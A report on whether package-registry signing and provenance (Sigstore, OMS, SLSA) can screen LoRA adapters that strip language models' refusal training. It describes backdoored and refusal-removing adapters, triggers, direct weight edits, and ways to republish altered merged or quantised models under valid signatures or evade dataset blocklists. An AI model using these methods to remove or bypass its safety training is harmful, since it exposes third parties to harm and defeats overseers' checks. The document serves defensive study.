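# Package-registry security as a model for screening LoRA adapters that remove safety training

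## LoRA adapters, safety training and package registries: the background

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. Low-rank adaptation is a method of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. For example, someone can train an adapter for drafting insurance letters and publish it. Anyone who has the base model, meaning the model the author made the adapter for, can load the two together. Some adapters, called safety-removing adapters, remove or greatly weaken the base model's trained refusal of harmful requests.

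Software developers have faced a related problem for years. They install packages written by strangers from public registries where almost anyone can publish, and some of those packages turn out to be malicious. The registries responded with cryptographic signatures, records of where a file came from, malware scanners and human review. Security organisations now recommend much the same measures for adapters. But an adapter that removes safety training need not contain any malicious code, and the person who downloads it may want exactly what it does.

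### Registries and model hubs

A registry is a public service from which developers download software packages. Two of the best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. npm describes its registry as a database of packages, each consisting of software and metadata. New users start by signing up for an account. According to npm, they can then share code with any other user, or run someone else's package without downloading it first. A package is a program, and it generally runs with the permissions of whoever started it.

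A model hub does for models roughly what a package registry does for code. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Hugging Face's *The Model Hub* defines it as the place where community members store, find and share model checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Publishing a model there is about as easy as publishing a package on npm, since it requires only an account and an access token, according to Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide.

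Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025, and reported that users increasingly make adapters and other derivatives themselves. Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. The 200 most popular models take almost half of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads. A hub's staff could in principle examine the most popular models by hand, but there are too many rarely downloaded ones, including adapters from unknown accounts, for them to review.

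Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, that adapters reach users without any institutional review. This is a fair description of how hubs treat a model's behaviour, but it is too strong for code. Hugging Face partners with the firm Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to the *Hugging Face* guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

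### How an adapter changes a model

A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in those tables. LoRA leaves the original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it from two thin matrices, B and A. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the result as

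W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix and the rank r is 16, then B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W entry by entry. The adapter's author chooses r, which limits how many independent directions the correction can have (hence "low-rank"), and α, which scales the correction. Training usually starts with B full of zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

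The full matrix holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072 (65,536 each), or about 0.8% as many. For a square matrix of width d, the share is 2r/d, so adapters are relatively bigger on small models, whose matrices are narrower. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), a software vendor's account of reproducing an attack, describes an adapter with rank 16 and α of 32 on a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. The adapter took up about 35 megabytes, and the base model roughly 1 gigabyte.

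An adapter usually modifies many of the model's matrices and contains a pair of thin matrices for each. A user can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in and out, or merge it into the model by computing W' once and saving the result. After a merge, there is no adapter file to inspect, only a complete model that differs slightly from the original.

The formula limits the rank of the correction but not what the correction does, so an adapter for insurance letters and one that removes refusal can have the same size, shape and file format. The behaviour comes from W', the sum of the original weights and the correction. Someone who screens only the adapter file doesn't have that sum, because the file contains only the difference between the original model and the adapted one.

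### Refusal and how models lose it

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, through safety training. They train it on examples of the replies they want, including refusals, and reward the kinds of replies that people prefer when comparing several. This training adjusts the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and later changes to those weights can disrupt its refusals.

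Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, studied how LoRA fine-tuning disrupts refusal inside Llama-2-chat-7B, an older chat model from Meta. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests with safe replies from ordinary exchanges. When they ran the same classifiers on versions of the model with LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer. They attribute this to fine-tuning altering the internal features that refusal depends on, so that the refusal mechanism no longer activates. They also prove that updates learned from harmless prompts overlap with the weights involved in refusal. The proof assumes that harmless prompts activate those weights, which is plausible, but most of the argument depends on that assumption.

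Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could compromise safety training, and Lermen and Rogers-Smith reported something similar for LoRA in 2024. Newer models are also vulnerable. In their survey, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on data that included 5% harmful questions with compliant answers. The models then refused only 4% and 6% of 100 harmful queries, respectively, which gives attack success rates (the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies) of 96% and 94%.

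Fine-tuning on harmful data reliably removes refusal. Careless fine-tuning on harmless data can remove it too, but the evidence is more mixed than the warnings suggest. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and used a separate reward model to score the safety of its replies. The score fell from about 5 to below 1. It fell only to 4 early in training, when the weights were changing quickly, and most of the drop came later, as the changes slowed. In the survey's experiments, however, a single pass over 5,000 harmless examples lowered the Qwen model's refusal rate only from 100% to 99% and raised the Llama model's from 82% to 95%. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in model, data and measure, but they do mean that a publisher who trains on harmless data can't tell from the data alone whether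 refusal survived.

Someone can also change a model's weights directly, without training data. Wang and colleagues did a version of this to check their method. They added a fixed displacement to a model's weights, and safety fell steadily as they enlarged the displacement. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, cites an example from outside the laboratory. The makers of PoisonGPT altered the model's parameters directly and published it on Hugging Face. Their aim was misinformation, so PoisonGPT is a precedent for the technique but not for using it to remove refusals.

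### What a bad adapter repository may contain

A repository on a hub is a folder that may contain configuration files, scripts and a model card, which is the publisher's own description, alongside the weights. The most obvious danger is ordinary malicious code in one of these other files. It attacks the downloader's computer, as it would in an npm package, and a scanner can look for it. Loading a file in some older model formats can also run code. The safetensors format, now common for adapters, stores labelled arrays of numbers and cannot include a program that runs on loading.

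A backdoor differs because it is stored in the adapter's weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes the typical case, in which an attacker publishes an adapter that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger is present. The trigger might be a rare word, a topic, a language or a long template. Because of this variety, the survey by Li and colleagues treats triggers as a class of conditions, and searching for one is harder than searching for a string.

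A general loss of refusal needs no trigger. The survey calls this "safety alignment drift", a significant departure from the model's original safety policy across a broad range of inputs (the term also covers models that refuse too much). The adapted model tends to comply with harmful requests made in plain words. In one sense this is the least hidden of the dangers, since a handful of test questions would usually expose it, but someone has to load the adapter on its base model to ask them. Code scanners and trigger searches would miss the problem because the file contains no code and no trigger.

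The categories can overlap, since an attacker can plant a backdoor that switches off refusal. Li and colleagues tested such an attack by merging a backdoored adapter with a useful one. The merge reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate on 99 test prompts from 98–99% to 9–10%. The model's accuracy on a standard question-answering test changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who judged the merged adapter by its advertised task would not have noticed the change in refusals.

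### Who wants the removal, and who knows about it

The same LoRA adapter that removes safety training can be a trap for one user and useful to another, depending on whether the publisher discloses the removal and whether the user wants it.

Sometimes the publisher does not disclose that an adapter removes safety training, and the user does not want it removed. Most of the research concerns this deceived downloader. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a producer who trains an adapter for a stated task and publishes it, and a consumer who downloads, merges and deploys it without any independent way to verify the training data or the author. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests, the harm falls on the company that deployed it, on its customers, and on anyone whom the harmful answers help to injure. Screening would exist to protect the downloader.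 A publisher who fine-tuned carelessly may not know that refusal has weakened, and would sign the file in good faith.

When the publisher discloses the removal and the user does not want it, little harm follows as long as the user reads the model card. But OWASP notes that merged models are very popular on Hugging Face, and individuals and small groups there routinely adapt and redistribute other people's models. Someone who downloads a later version may get the altered weights without the warning. Screening would help the downloader in this case too, mostly by keeping an accurate description attached to the file.

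When a publisher discloses that an adapter removes safety training and the user wants that, neither has a complaint. Some users have respectable reasons, such as testing a safety filter or writing crime fiction, and others want help with something dangerous. Any harm falls on third parties, and a warning to downloaders would advertise the adapter. Screening could then only mean enforcing a hub's rules against the wishes of both the publisher and the user.

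The last combination is a silent publisher and a willing user. The publisher might leave the removal off the model card to avoid moderators, and tell users about it in a chat group. The possible victims are again third parties, but without a label the hub would have to discover the change itself. Something similar has happened with other models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how, after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Those models have nothing to do with refusal, but the episode suggests that a single hub's ban may achieve little when users want the files.

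Hubs accept some duty to third parties. Hugging Face has written of its responsibility as a host for amplifying harm to its users "and the world more broadly". According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by the outside monitoring service ConductAtlas, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and the company can remove content and suspend accounts. The policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces also restricts content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". It is debatable how these clauses apply to adapters that remove safety training. The malicious-code clause could cover any model that will write a virus on request, or only files that are themselves attacks. The eSafety Commissioner notes that Hugging Face says it removes models that break its policies, but that users have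 reportedly uploaded models that can produce harmful material.

Package security developed mainly to protect people who are tricked into downloading malicious packages. Signatures let developers check that a package comes from a publisher they already trust, and scanner alerts help people who want to avoid malware. Registries also delete malicious packages, which mostly protects those who would have installed them. Adapters that remove safety training are different because some people want a model that never refuses.

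### The proposal to treat adapters like packages

The most detailed case for borrowing from package security is in OWASP's 2025 entry, which lists malicious LoRA adapters among supply-chain risks. In a closely related scenario from the entry, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove key safety features, tunes it to do well in insurance and on safety benchmarks, and puts it on Hugging Face for victims who trust the benchmark scores. According to the entry, published models come with no strong assurance of origin. Its remedies include vetting suppliers, keeping a signed inventory of components, using only models from verifiable sources, and checking signatures and file hashes (short fingerprints that change if the file does).

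OWASP (2026) released a revised list in August 2026. It keeps supply chain as a category, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this category covers adapters and model artifacts that attackers might poison, tamper with or replace. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, supply chain drops from third to fourth, and the next entry, on data and model poisoning, includes "fine-tuning subversion". An adapter that removes safety training could fall under poisoning because it subverts the model. If it also deceives its user, it is an untrustworthy artifact and could fall under supply chain too.

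Others draw the same analogy. Red Hat complains that people scan programs for viruses and sign container images (packaged applications) before deploying them, but do neither for safetensors files. In their survey, Li and colleagues explicitly cite software supply-chain security and call for cryptographic signing of adapters, verification of their provenance, and community vetting before a platform lists them.

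The attacks that prompted the survey's and Red Hat's recommendations were backdoors, aimed at users who did not want them. Neither recommendation is based on a test of whether signing or scanning catches an adapter that only stops a model from refusing requests. Both the survey and OWASP call for more than package checks. The survey recommends audits that include behavioural testing and comparison with known clean adapters. OWASP advises buyers to red-team a model, or attack it themselves, before adopting it, because a publisher can tune a model to pass published benchmarks. It also concedes that static inspection of a model offers little assurance. The announcement of a talk at OWASP's November 2026 conference went further, objecting that most security tools for this supply chain go no further than verifying provenance, since a signed manifest proves who published a model but not what its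 weights contain.

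## What a signature and a provenance record prove about an adapter

A signature on a LoRA adapter is cryptographic proof that a given key or identity was used to sign those exact bytes. A provenance record is a signed statement of where and how someone made the file, and from what inputs. Neither proves how a model will behave with the adapter loaded, though a provenance record can contain clues, such as the name of a training dataset.

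### Signing with Sigstore

Traditional signing depends on a long-lived pair of keys. A developer signs each release with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which users need in order to check the signature. Developers lose private keys, thieves steal them, and users often can't tell whose public key they have. Sigstore is a free signing service with the backing of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It replaces the long-lived key with an ordinary login. Following the description in Sigstore's *Overview*, the publisher of an adapter would sign it like this:

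1. The publisher runs a signing program, which creates a fresh pair of keys, and logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google. The provider issues a token containing the publisher's email address. An automated build system can log in too, and its token names the workflow that is running.
2. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. If the token is genuine, Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
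3. The program computes a hash of each file in the adapter's folder, signs the list of hashes with the private key, and throws the private key away.
4. The program sends a hash of what it signed, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. The log adds a timestamp, so users can later confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.
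5. A user who downloads the adapter recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. The user's program also confirms that the certificate came from Sigstore and that the log contains the entry, and it compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expected.

Much of a signature's protection comes from comparing the signer's identity with the publisher the user expects. Anyone with an email address can get a certificate, so a signature from an unknown account is as valid as one from a famous laboratory. A user who has no particular publisher in mind learns only that somebody signed the file.

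If every step succeeds, the user knows that someone who could log in as this identity signed exactly these files at about this time. Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of who is signing, so someone who takes over a publisher's account can get a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. The certificate will appear in a public log, where the publisher could notice it, but Sigstore's *Security model* makes clear that Fulcio does not watch the log on anyone's behalf, so the misuse may go unnoticed if nobody checks.

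A signature also doesn't prove that the signer made the file. Someone could download a stranger's adapter, sign it and publish it under a new name, and the signature would verify. The log might help settle a later dispute over who made the adapter, since an entry shows that the file existed by the time it was logged.

### Signing a model that consists of many files

If the publisher signs each file in an adapter's repository separately, a user can end up with files from different versions that all have valid signatures. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format avoids this with one signature over a list of all the files and their hashes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software library in April 2025. *An Introduction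 to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) gave the format its name and specification that June.

An OMS signature is a claim that a particular identity approved a set of files together. This is useful for adapters because the set can include the model card. If someone copies a signed adapter and deletes the publisher's warning from the signed card that the adapter no longer refuses harmful requests, the copy fails verification.

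The format works with Sigstore, company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys. With the last two, users learn little about who the signer is unless they can connect the key to a person or company some other way. Google wrote that the library lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created, assuming that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. An attacker who changes the weights before signing gets a valid signature on the changed weights.

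The OMS format had a place for extra information such as training data sources, but this was not yet supported in mid-2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the same release, likewise calls trusted provenance for machine learning a future step. So an OMS signature need not include a record of how the adapter was trained.

Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's security team worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that automatically signs models during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that a "signed" label on Kaggle confirms a model's authenticity, but the label confirms only that a particular account uploaded the files, not that the account's owner trained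 them.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models but that users still had to set up verification by hand when they deployed one. Red Hat ships a component that verifies models before they start, but automatic enforcement in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers, was only a proposal. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle, since Kliukovkin measured that hashing a model during its download added less than 0.1% to delivery time. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%, but the models tested were 2 to 140 gigabytes, and most adapters are far smaller.

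### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

A signature does not show how the publisher made the file. A provenance record is supposed to show that, and the main standard for software is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). An SLSA provenance record describes who or what built an artifact, by which process and from which inputs. SLSA's *Build* page defines the levels, which rise as the record becomes harder to forge.

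At level 1 a record exists, but it may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA describes it as "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record itself. Level 3 requires the platform to isolate runs from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps that the user controls. Forging a level 3 record should require a vulnerability that most attackers can't exploit. (Level 0 means no record at all.)

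The important change comes between levels 1 and 2, when someone other than the publisher starts vouching for the process. A level 3 record supports the claim that the named platform ran the recorded process with the recorded parameters and produced a file with the recorded hash. This would stop an adapter's publisher from training on one machine and attaching the record of a different run.

But the provenance record may omit inputs that matter. In SLSA's build model, the user controls the steps inside the build environment, and those steps can fetch further inputs, which the record lists only on a best-effort basis. A training script could download a second dataset halfway through the run, and a level 3 platform that is working correctly might sign a record that omits that dataset.

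Many hobbyists would also struggle to produce a strong record. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) explains that nobody can generate trustworthy provenance on a personal development machine. Someone who trains an adapter on a home gaming computer would have to move to a hosted service with suitable hardware to get past level 1. OpenSSF recommends that registries not require provenance for every package, partly because some have a mandate to let anyone publish quickly.

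OpenSSF also warns that provenance doesn't make a package inherently secure or trustworthy. Users still have to follow the links to the source code and judge for themselves, and working out the intentions of the people behind a package is out of scope. SLSA has the same limit. The first threat on its list is a producer who deliberately harms users. According to the list, SLSA's controls can't directly mitigate this threat, so users need some other reason to trust the producer.

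SLSA's example of such a producer is SpySheriff, a malicious program whose makers sold it as protection against spyware. SLSA suggests that provenance could help a little with a malicious open-source program, because the harmful part would have to appear in public source code. A package's provenance leads a reviewer to code, which SLSA recommends trusting over individuals because it is "static and analyzable". The analogy with adapters is weaker here because an adapter's provenance leads to a training script and a dataset. The script may be identical for a harmless adapter and for one that removes refusal. The dataset is more informative, but the reviewer still has to predict what training on it did.

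### What an adapter's record would have to name

The fields in a standard SLSA record could describe a training run. They include a build type, external parameters, a list of resolved dependencies and the identity of the builder. For an adapter, the build type would be LoRA fine-tuning, the parameters would be the training settings, and the dependencies would include the base model and the data. The following table lists what each part would need to contain and who besides the publisher could vouch for it.

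| Part of the record | What it needs to contain | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hashes of its weight files | A build platform that loaded them; users can compare the hashes with their own copy |
| Training data | Hashes of the data after any filtering, and the order of examples | A build platform, if the data entered as a recorded input; otherwise only the publisher |
| Recipe | Rank, α, target matrices, learning rate, number of passes, random seed | A build platform, if these were recorded parameters; users can read the rank from the adapter's shape |
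| Code | Exact versions of the training script and its libraries, and the hardware | A build platform for the script, but perhaps not for libraries that the script fetched later |

A provenance record has to identify the adapter's base model by the hash of the version used in training, because a model's owner can replace the files behind its name on a hub. Even with the right hash on record, a user can still load the adapter onto a different base.

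If the publisher fills in the whole provenance record on a home computer and signs it, every entry is the publisher's own claim. The signature proves that the publisher wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it would be just as valid if the entries were false.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records for the whole life of a model, and its example of a training-data record mixes very different kinds of evidence. The publisher hashes every document and combines the hashes into a single one, called a Merkle root, which commits the publisher to that exact collection. The same record states that all the data is licensed and that a screen for poisoned documents flagged none. Anyone with the documents can recompute the root. The other two statements rest on the issuer's word unless someone repeats the work. (The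 proposal is an individual's draft for the internet standards body, the IETF, and this version expired in October 2026.)

In Sharif's scheme, the record for the weights includes a hash of the record for the training data. The hash links the two records but doesn't show that the weights came from that data. A publisher could list 5,000 harmless insurance letters, train on something else, and still link the records correctly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies the same gap in current approaches, which have no efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model.

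Provenance records would be more useful if they showed what kind of evidence supports each claim. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes an inventory tool for AI systems that labels each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved. A hub could similarly mark an adapter's rank as measured from the file and its dataset as declared by the publisher. This would mislead users less than a single "verified" badge.

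### Retraining as a check on the record

Software developers can also test a provenance record by repeating the build. SLSA calls a build reproducible if the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output. When two or more independent platforms repeat a build and get the same result, users no longer have to trust any one of them. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite a reproducibility rate of more than 96% of packages for one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

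The equivalent check for an adapter is to retrain it from its provenance record. If the new file has the same hash as the published one, the record is almost certainly accurate, because a different dataset would practically never produce identical weights. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, since even an honest publisher's training run may not be repeatable.

Some causes of differences between training runs are easy to record. Training usually starts with random numbers in the matrix A and processes the examples in random order, so the record needs to include the random seed. Rounding is harder to account for. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the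 order in which they combine the parts can vary with the hardware or software version, and sometimes between runs on the same machine. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences carry forward.

Liu and Tsai found the same problem in a simpler calculation than retraining. Before people compress a model, they often run it over sample text to estimate how important each weight is. Liu and Tsai repeated the publisher's calculation with the same model, the same software release and a text file with the same hash. None of the 186 sets of importance values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, yet when they compressed the model with their own values, 141 of its 335 weight arrays came out different. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic and also updates the weights many times, so I expect exact matches between different machines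 to be rare.

Exact repetition is sometimes possible, though. When Liu and Tsai compressed a model ten times with the same program on the same machine, they got identical files every time, in all 16 configurations they tried. A verifier who copies the publisher's hardware and software closely enough might also be able to reproduce a training run exactly. But that would make the verifier less independent, and SLSA warns that verifiers who all run the same software can all be compromised by the same attack.

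A verifier could instead accept a near match, but this could let a dishonest publisher hide changes. Liu and Tsai made changes to a compressed model that were too small for their statistical tests to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. Changing one word is a much smaller change than removing refusal, but the result shows that nearly identical weights don't guarantee the same behaviour.

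Even an exact match between a retrained adapter and the original would confirm only the file's history. If the recorded dataset trains a model to answer harmful questions, faithful retraining will produce the same harmful adapter.

### A truthful, signed adapter that removes refusal

Suppose a publisher, Dana, wants to make an adapter that stops Qwen3-4B-Instruct from refusing. She collects harmful questions, writes compliant answers and mixes them into an ordinary instruction dataset. Li and colleagues removed most of this model's refusals with a similar mixture, so Dana's plan is realistic. She trains on a hosted platform that meets SLSA level 3 and records the data, base model, settings and code as inputs. Her model card describes the dataset accurately. She signs the folder through Sigstore and uploads it.

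A careful user downloads the adapter and checks the signature first. The hashes match, the certificate is genuine, the log contains the entry, and the identity is Dana's, as the user expected. The OMS list covers the weights, the configuration and the model card, all unchanged since Dana signed them. The platform's signature on the provenance record is also valid, and the record lists the training script that Dana published. The user's copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct has the same hash as the base model in the record. As a best case, suppose that the user also rents identical hardware, retrains the adapter and gets the same file, bit for bit.

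Every check passes, and the user now has an adapter that removes safety training. The cryptography worked and Dana did not lie. A longer hash or a better-protected build platform would change nothing, because every check gave a correct result and none of them tested whether the model would still refuse harmful requests.

Dana's honesty helps only users who read her model card. If she had left it blank, the same checks would have passed, since none of them requires a publisher to describe how a model behaves. The provenance record would still list the dataset, but users would have to open it and recognise what the dataset was for.

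A careless publisher is harder to catch by reading the provenance record. Suppose Dana had trained the adapter on harmless examples and accidentally weakened refusal. The record would list a dataset with nothing objectionable in it, so neither Dana nor the user could tell from the record that anything had gone wrong.

### What the checks do catch

Signatures and provenance records work well for detecting when the adapter a user received differs from the one they expected. In several realistic attacks, that is enough to stop an adapter that removes safety training.

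Signatures and provenance records most clearly help against tampering after release. If an attacker breaks into a hub, or into a company's own storage, and replaces a harmless insurance adapter with one that removes refusal, the new file has a different hash, so verification fails before anyone loads it. In a similar attack on Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage its customers downloaded from. According to SLSA, a provenance record would have shown that the file did not come from the usual build.

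Signatures also help against impersonation if the user knows which identity to expect. An attacker who publishes an adapter in a well-known laboratory's name can't get a certificate for the laboratory's identity without taking over one of its accounts. But the attacker can register a similar-looking name and sign under that, and verification will succeed for a user who copies the expected identity from the attacker's page.

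An adapter's signature covers only the adapter, so it would remain valid if someone bundled a harmless adapter with a copy of the base model that had been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The user would catch the swap by comparing that copy's hash with the base-model hash in the adapter's provenance record, or by verifying a signature from the base model's developer.

Finally, a record may name a dataset already known to be harmful. A hub or company could keep a list of such datasets and reject any adapter whose record includes one. This would catch honest publishers like Dana, and careless ones who didn't check their data. A publisher could easily evade the list on purpose, because deleting one line gives the dataset a new hash. Hashing each document separately, as Sharif proposes, would still expose the documents that remain, if the publisher discloses the individual hashes and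 not only the Merkle root. Rewording every document would defeat per-document hashing too.

### Why merging and quantising lose the signature

The original signature is useful only if the user has the original files. Many users convert an adapter before running it, or download a model that someone else has converted, and conversion produces new files with new hashes.

Merging is the simplest case. The base model's developer may have signed the original matrices W, and the adapter's publisher may have signed the thin matrices A and B, but neither signed the merged matrices W', so W' fails verification against either signature even if the merge was honest.

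Quantising has the same effect. It stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, so that a model fits on a smaller computer. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 with suitable files recorded enough about the conversion software and machine for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record alone. Nineteen of the model cards listed the software release, but none listed the compiler or processor type.

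Liu and Tsai tried to recreate two quantised files from each of four repositories that published their full-precision weights and calibration data. Once they supplied the missing details, which were one compiler setting and the precision chosen for each array of weights, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard desktop processor. The eighth file did not match because it came from an older software release, whose output also depended on the processor of the machine that built it.

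The person who converts a model can sign the result, but as Liu and Tsai point out, that signature proves where the quantised file came from, not that it is a faithful copy of the original. Someone could take a signed model that refuses harmful requests, merge in an adapter that removes safety training, quantise the result and publish it as a plain 4-bit version of the original. Their signature on the file would still be valid. To detect the substitution using hashes, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the files.

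Repeating a merge should be easier than repeating a training run, since it takes one multiplication and one addition per matrix. The verifier would need both original files, the numerical precision and the software version, and might still get a different result because of rounding. If the signed original had already lost its refusals, an accurate conversion would preserve the problem and the comparison would find no mismatch. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect malicious original weights.

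### Signed claims and the case for signing anyway

The fullest plan for going beyond signatures alone is *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. It recommends that publishers attach signed claims to their models. A claim might state that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A". Users decide which identities they trust, then verify that the claim came from one of them.

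CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs the files, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, and eventually adds detailed claims that software can check against company policy. Whoever fine-tunes, merges or quantises a model creates a new signature for the result. If the chain of signatures is unbroken, a user could trace a merged model back to both the base model and the adapter, although each link would still depend on the signer's honesty.

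CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that publishers also have to test their models. Its charter excludes content safety from the group's scope, including models that write malware or phishing messages. CoSAI doesn't present signing as a safety test, and its paper is not evidence that signing protects against adapters that remove safety training.

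Signing adapters is still useful, whether or not anything can be detected in the weights, partly because it makes signers accountable. If a signed claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting the signer, and the signer will find it hard to deny having made the claim (though a publisher could still say that someone stole the account). If a company discovers that an adapter in one of its products has removed refusal, and it has kept good records, it can search for the same hash in its other products and recheck everything else from the same signer. With unsigned files, an investigator may have only an account name and a model card that anyone with access could have edited.

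Signatures also let users restrict themselves to publishers they trust. A bank could configure its servers to load only adapters signed by its own staff and three named suppliers. The servers would then reject an anonymous adapter that removes refusal, without anyone having to work out what was wrong with it. This is probably the most useful thing a signature can do for a deceived downloader. However, a short list of trusted publishers would exclude most of the independent developers on Hugging Face. It also wouldn't catch mistakes by the publishers on the list, such as a supplier weakening refusal by accident.

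Accountability depends on the signer having something to lose. SLSA reasonably allows pseudonyms because open-source projects care more about an account's history than its owner's legal name. A publisher with five years of good work under a pseudonym would not want to lose that reputation, but someone with a new account can abandon it and sign the next adapter under another name.

Dana's case is different again, because she has made no false claim. Under CoSAI's scheme, nobody has grounds to distrust her signature. A hub could still remove her adapter, but it would need a rule against removing refusal, because checking the signature wouldn't exclude the adapter. Users who want a model without refusals have good reason to check Dana's signature, since it assures them that they are getting her adapter and not somebody else's malware.

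## Package registries in use: adoption of signing and provenance, and attacks that got through

In the example of Dana's adapter, the publisher voluntarily signed everything and produced a strong provenance record. Most publishers on real registries don't do this. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, is an exception because it has required signatures since 2005. npm and PyPI added provenance records more recently, and in 2026 attackers published malicious npm packages with valid provenance records.

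### Signing on four registries up to 2023

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared PyPI, Maven Central, Hugging Face and Docker Hub, which distributes container images. They included only packages with at least five versions, or at least five commits (saved sets of changes) on Hugging Face, where users sign individual commits. They counted how many items had a signature, then checked whether the signatures were valid.

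| Registry | Policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Valid share of those signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

From 2015 to 2023, publishers signed 94.1% of files on Maven Central and 1.2% on PyPI. Both registries used the same signing method, so the difficulty of the method can't explain the gap. The obvious difference is that Maven Central required signing.

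The mandate produced many signatures, but more than a quarter of those from 2023 failed verification. Almost all the failures involved the public key, which had often expired or could not be found. The test was a little strict, because it counted a signature as failed if the key had expired by the time of the study, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. Still, among Maven Central files whose keys eventually expired, 16.8% were signed after the expiry date.

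Docker Hub had the opposite pattern, with few signatures and no invalid ones. Its signing tool checks each signature as it creates it, so a publisher can't upload a bad one. None of the four registries combined a signing mandate with a tool like this. Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that doing both would produce many high-quality signatures, which seems likely, though they had no example to test.

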